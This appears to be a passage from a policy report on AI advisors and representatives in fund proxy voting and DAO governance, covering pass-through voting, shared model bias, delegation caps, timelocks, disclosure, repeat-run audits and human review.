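Proxy advisors could also gain influence. Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* that proxy advisors design the policies on these menus. Fund investors who have never heard of ISS or Glass Lewis could therefore end up following their policies. An AI voting advisor could gain followers in the same way if a fund offered its policy as an option.

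Brav and colleagues estimate that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have had a different result if the program had applied to all of Vanguard's index assets. In 2024, two dissident shareholder proposals that Vanguard supported would have failed, while in 2025 the program would have helped some activists whom Vanguard opposed. Splitting up a large bloc takes votes away from whichever side it had supported. The estimate assumes that other investors would make the same choices as the early participants, who may be unusual. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which found that participants leaned toward management.

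The program also gives more say to investors, who know less about most proposals than Vanguard's stewardship staff do, and Vanguard has less reason to pay for research if it controls fewer votes. Brav and colleagues therefore want large managers to keep some voting power, at least initially. They see pass-through voting mainly as a way to represent different preferences, and think it is unlikely to bring in better information from retail investors.

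Demand for such programs is uncertain. In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 55% expressed strong interest in them. But according to Hu and colleagues, fewer than 5% of the retail accounts that BlackRock invited had joined its program, compared with about a quarter of eligible institutional assets.

### A personal AI representative for each investor

A menu of policies can't cover every combination of views, and few investors would vote on hundreds of proposals themselves. Fulay and colleagues propose AI representatives to solve both problems.

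An investor would first describe her background and her views on subjects likely to come up, such as climate policy. She would answer multiple-choice questions about her positions and open-ended questions to help the model learn her reasons. The researchers think long interviews would make the model more accurate, but they would take more of her time. She could update her answers later or give instructions before a particular meeting.

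For each proposal, the model then estimates the probability that she would support it. The fund weights each investor's estimate by the size of her investment:

estimated support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability of support).

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their probabilities of support at 90%, 40% and 20%. Estimated support is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 61%.

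If the fund instead rounds each probability to a yes or no, only the first investor counts as a supporter and support is 50%. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round, and whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. Voting entirely with the majority would turn 61% support into 100% of the fund's votes, much like the winner-take-all rule in Event Horizon's pool on Arbitrum.

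The representative would notify the investor of each decision and give its reasons. She could then correct its mistakes or add context for future votes. This could make her more interested in the issues, or she might stop reading the notifications after a few weeks.

The simpler way to personalize the model is to use the same one for every investor and change only the description in the prompt. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on each investor's past decisions. Fine-tuning may be more accurate, but a model trained only on an investor's environmental votes might do badly on a merger.

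One objection to the simpler version is that millions of representatives could share the same bias. If the model overestimates everyone's support by four points, the fund's total will be four points too high whether it has a thousand investors or a million. Fulay and colleagues themselves warn of unintended "algorithmic convergence", and want investors to be able to choose among models with different philosophies of governance. Fine-tuning might not remove the shared error if all the personal models start from the same base model.

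A fund could measure part of this problem by assigning its investors at random to two base models. The two groups should have nearly the same views, so if support for a proposal is 57% among one group's representatives and 49% among the other's, the models probably caused the difference. To detect an error that both models share, the fund would instead have to compare the representatives' votes with the investors' own decisions.

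The nearest human alternative to AI representatives is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders discuss the issues and write guidelines for the fund. Members could hear from experts and change their minds, and their errors would not all come from one model. But assemblies would take a lot of time, and the people who agreed to take part might not be typical. Fulay and colleagues suggest that assemblies and AI representatives could complement each other. The AI representatives they propose have no test results yet, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible for a vote that misrepresented an investor.

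### Limits on delegation in DAOs

A DAO could make delegations expire after a year unless holders renew them, so that forgotten delegations lapse. This lowers a delegate's share only if its supporters renew less often than other delegates' supporters. If an AI delegate has 6 million of 20 million delegated votes and every delegate loses half its votes, the AI delegate keeps 3 million of 10 million, still 30%. With fewer delegated votes, the DAO would also find it harder to reach a quorum. If wallet software renewed delegations by default, expiry would have almost no effect.

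A cap on the votes any delegate can hold limits concentration more directly, as Kahng and colleagues' theoretical work on liquid democracy suggests, but a delegate could get around it by using several addresses. A cap also does not stop delegates from relying on the same advisor. If six delegates with 10% of the votes each secretly followed one AI model, they would comply with a 10% cap and still give the model a majority.

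Quadratic voting, one of several alternatives to ordinary token voting that *QOC DAO* discusses, also limits large holders. Casting n votes takes n² tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens can cast 100 votes, while 100 people with 100 tokens each can cast 1,000 in total. If those 100 people all follow one AI advisor, its advice guides ten times as many votes as the large holder can cast with the same number of tokens. Quadratic voting could therefore increase an advisor's following share if its users are mostly small holders.

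A delay before execution, called a timelock, leaves the votes unchanged but gives people time to notice a mistake. Messias and Ide counted 1,102 proposals that entered a timelock at Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap by June 2025, of which the DAOs executed 1,084. Someone may have stopped some of the other 18, and others may still have been waiting. Most proposals that pass may contain no serious mistake, so the high execution rate does not show that delays are useless. But a delay helps only if somebody examines the proposal independently of the AI advisor and has the power to stop it. It also slows the response to emergencies, unless the DAO makes exceptions.

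Changing how websites rank delegates could spread out new delegations. A random order would give smaller delegates more attention than listing the largest first, but it would also send some votes to people with little knowledge or interest. Messias and Ide propose instead matching holders with delegates who share their priorities, as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat compares voters' views with parties' positions. They did not test whether such a ranking would change anyone's choice. If a popular website used one AI model for all its matches, that model could influence which delegates vote on behalf of thousands of holders, even if every delegate it recommended was human.

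### Disclosure, repeat runs and human review

Managers and DAO delegates could disclose the base model and version they use, their voting policy, their main data suppliers, and whether the system reads other advisors' recommendations. They could also publish how often people override the system. US funds already report their votes on Form N-PX, so regulators could add a few questions to it. Regulators could then estimate how many votes depend on the same model and policy, and how often those votes could decide the outcome.

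Disclosure costs little, but it lowers anyone's following share only if investors or managers act on it. It would also show anyone who wanted to steer the votes which model or database to target. Regulators could reduce this risk by collecting the details privately and publishing only totals for each model.

Repeat runs would show how much a manager depends on a particular source. The manager could take 500 contested proposals, each with ISS's recommendation intact, removed and reversed, and run them five times on each of two base models. That makes

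500 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,000 runs.

Even at a dollar each, which is only a guess, the test would cost $15,000, far less than an analyst's annual salary. It would show how often the system copies ISS and how often a different model changes the recommendation. If the two models often gave different recommendations, the manager could send the proposals on which they differed to its staff. No published audit of this kind appears to exist for an AI system that votes at companies.

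On Polkadot, Cybergov already publishes the inputs and outputs of its AI delegate, so outsiders can attempt such a test. *QOC DAO* proposes another kind of record, in which people or AI agents score each option against criteria the DAO has weighted in advance. The scores would show whether two advisors disagree about the facts, such as a project's security risk, or only about the final choice. At first, AI agents would help with the scoring and people would make the final decision, but under the plan the agents would eventually make that decision too.

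*QOC DAO* also suggests using statistics to detect unusual evaluations that might be biased or malicious. But if most voters use the same model, the independent voters' evaluations will look unusual. A DAO should treat an unusual evaluation as a reason to examine the proposal, and should not discard the evaluation automatically.

Human review directly lowers the share of votes that follow the advisor when staff reach their own decisions, but it takes staff time. In the data that Hu and colleagues used, an average meeting had about 7.6 items, and management disagreed with ISS or Glass Lewis on about 18% of the items for which the data included the firms' recommendations. At those rates, an asset manager that votes at 3,000 meetings would have about 4,000 contested items a year. If each took an hour to review, two full-time employees could handle them over the year, but the work would take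 ten people if all the items came within ten weeks in spring.

A manager that no longer buys proxy advice would need another way to find contested items. It could send staff the items where two AI models disagree or an outside shareholder opposes the board, plus a random sample in case both models miss the same problem. Reviewers should write down their own decision before they see the AI's, since otherwise they may simply approve it. The manager could also add deliberately wrong recommendations to the review queue, count how many its staff catch, and remove them all before the votes go out.
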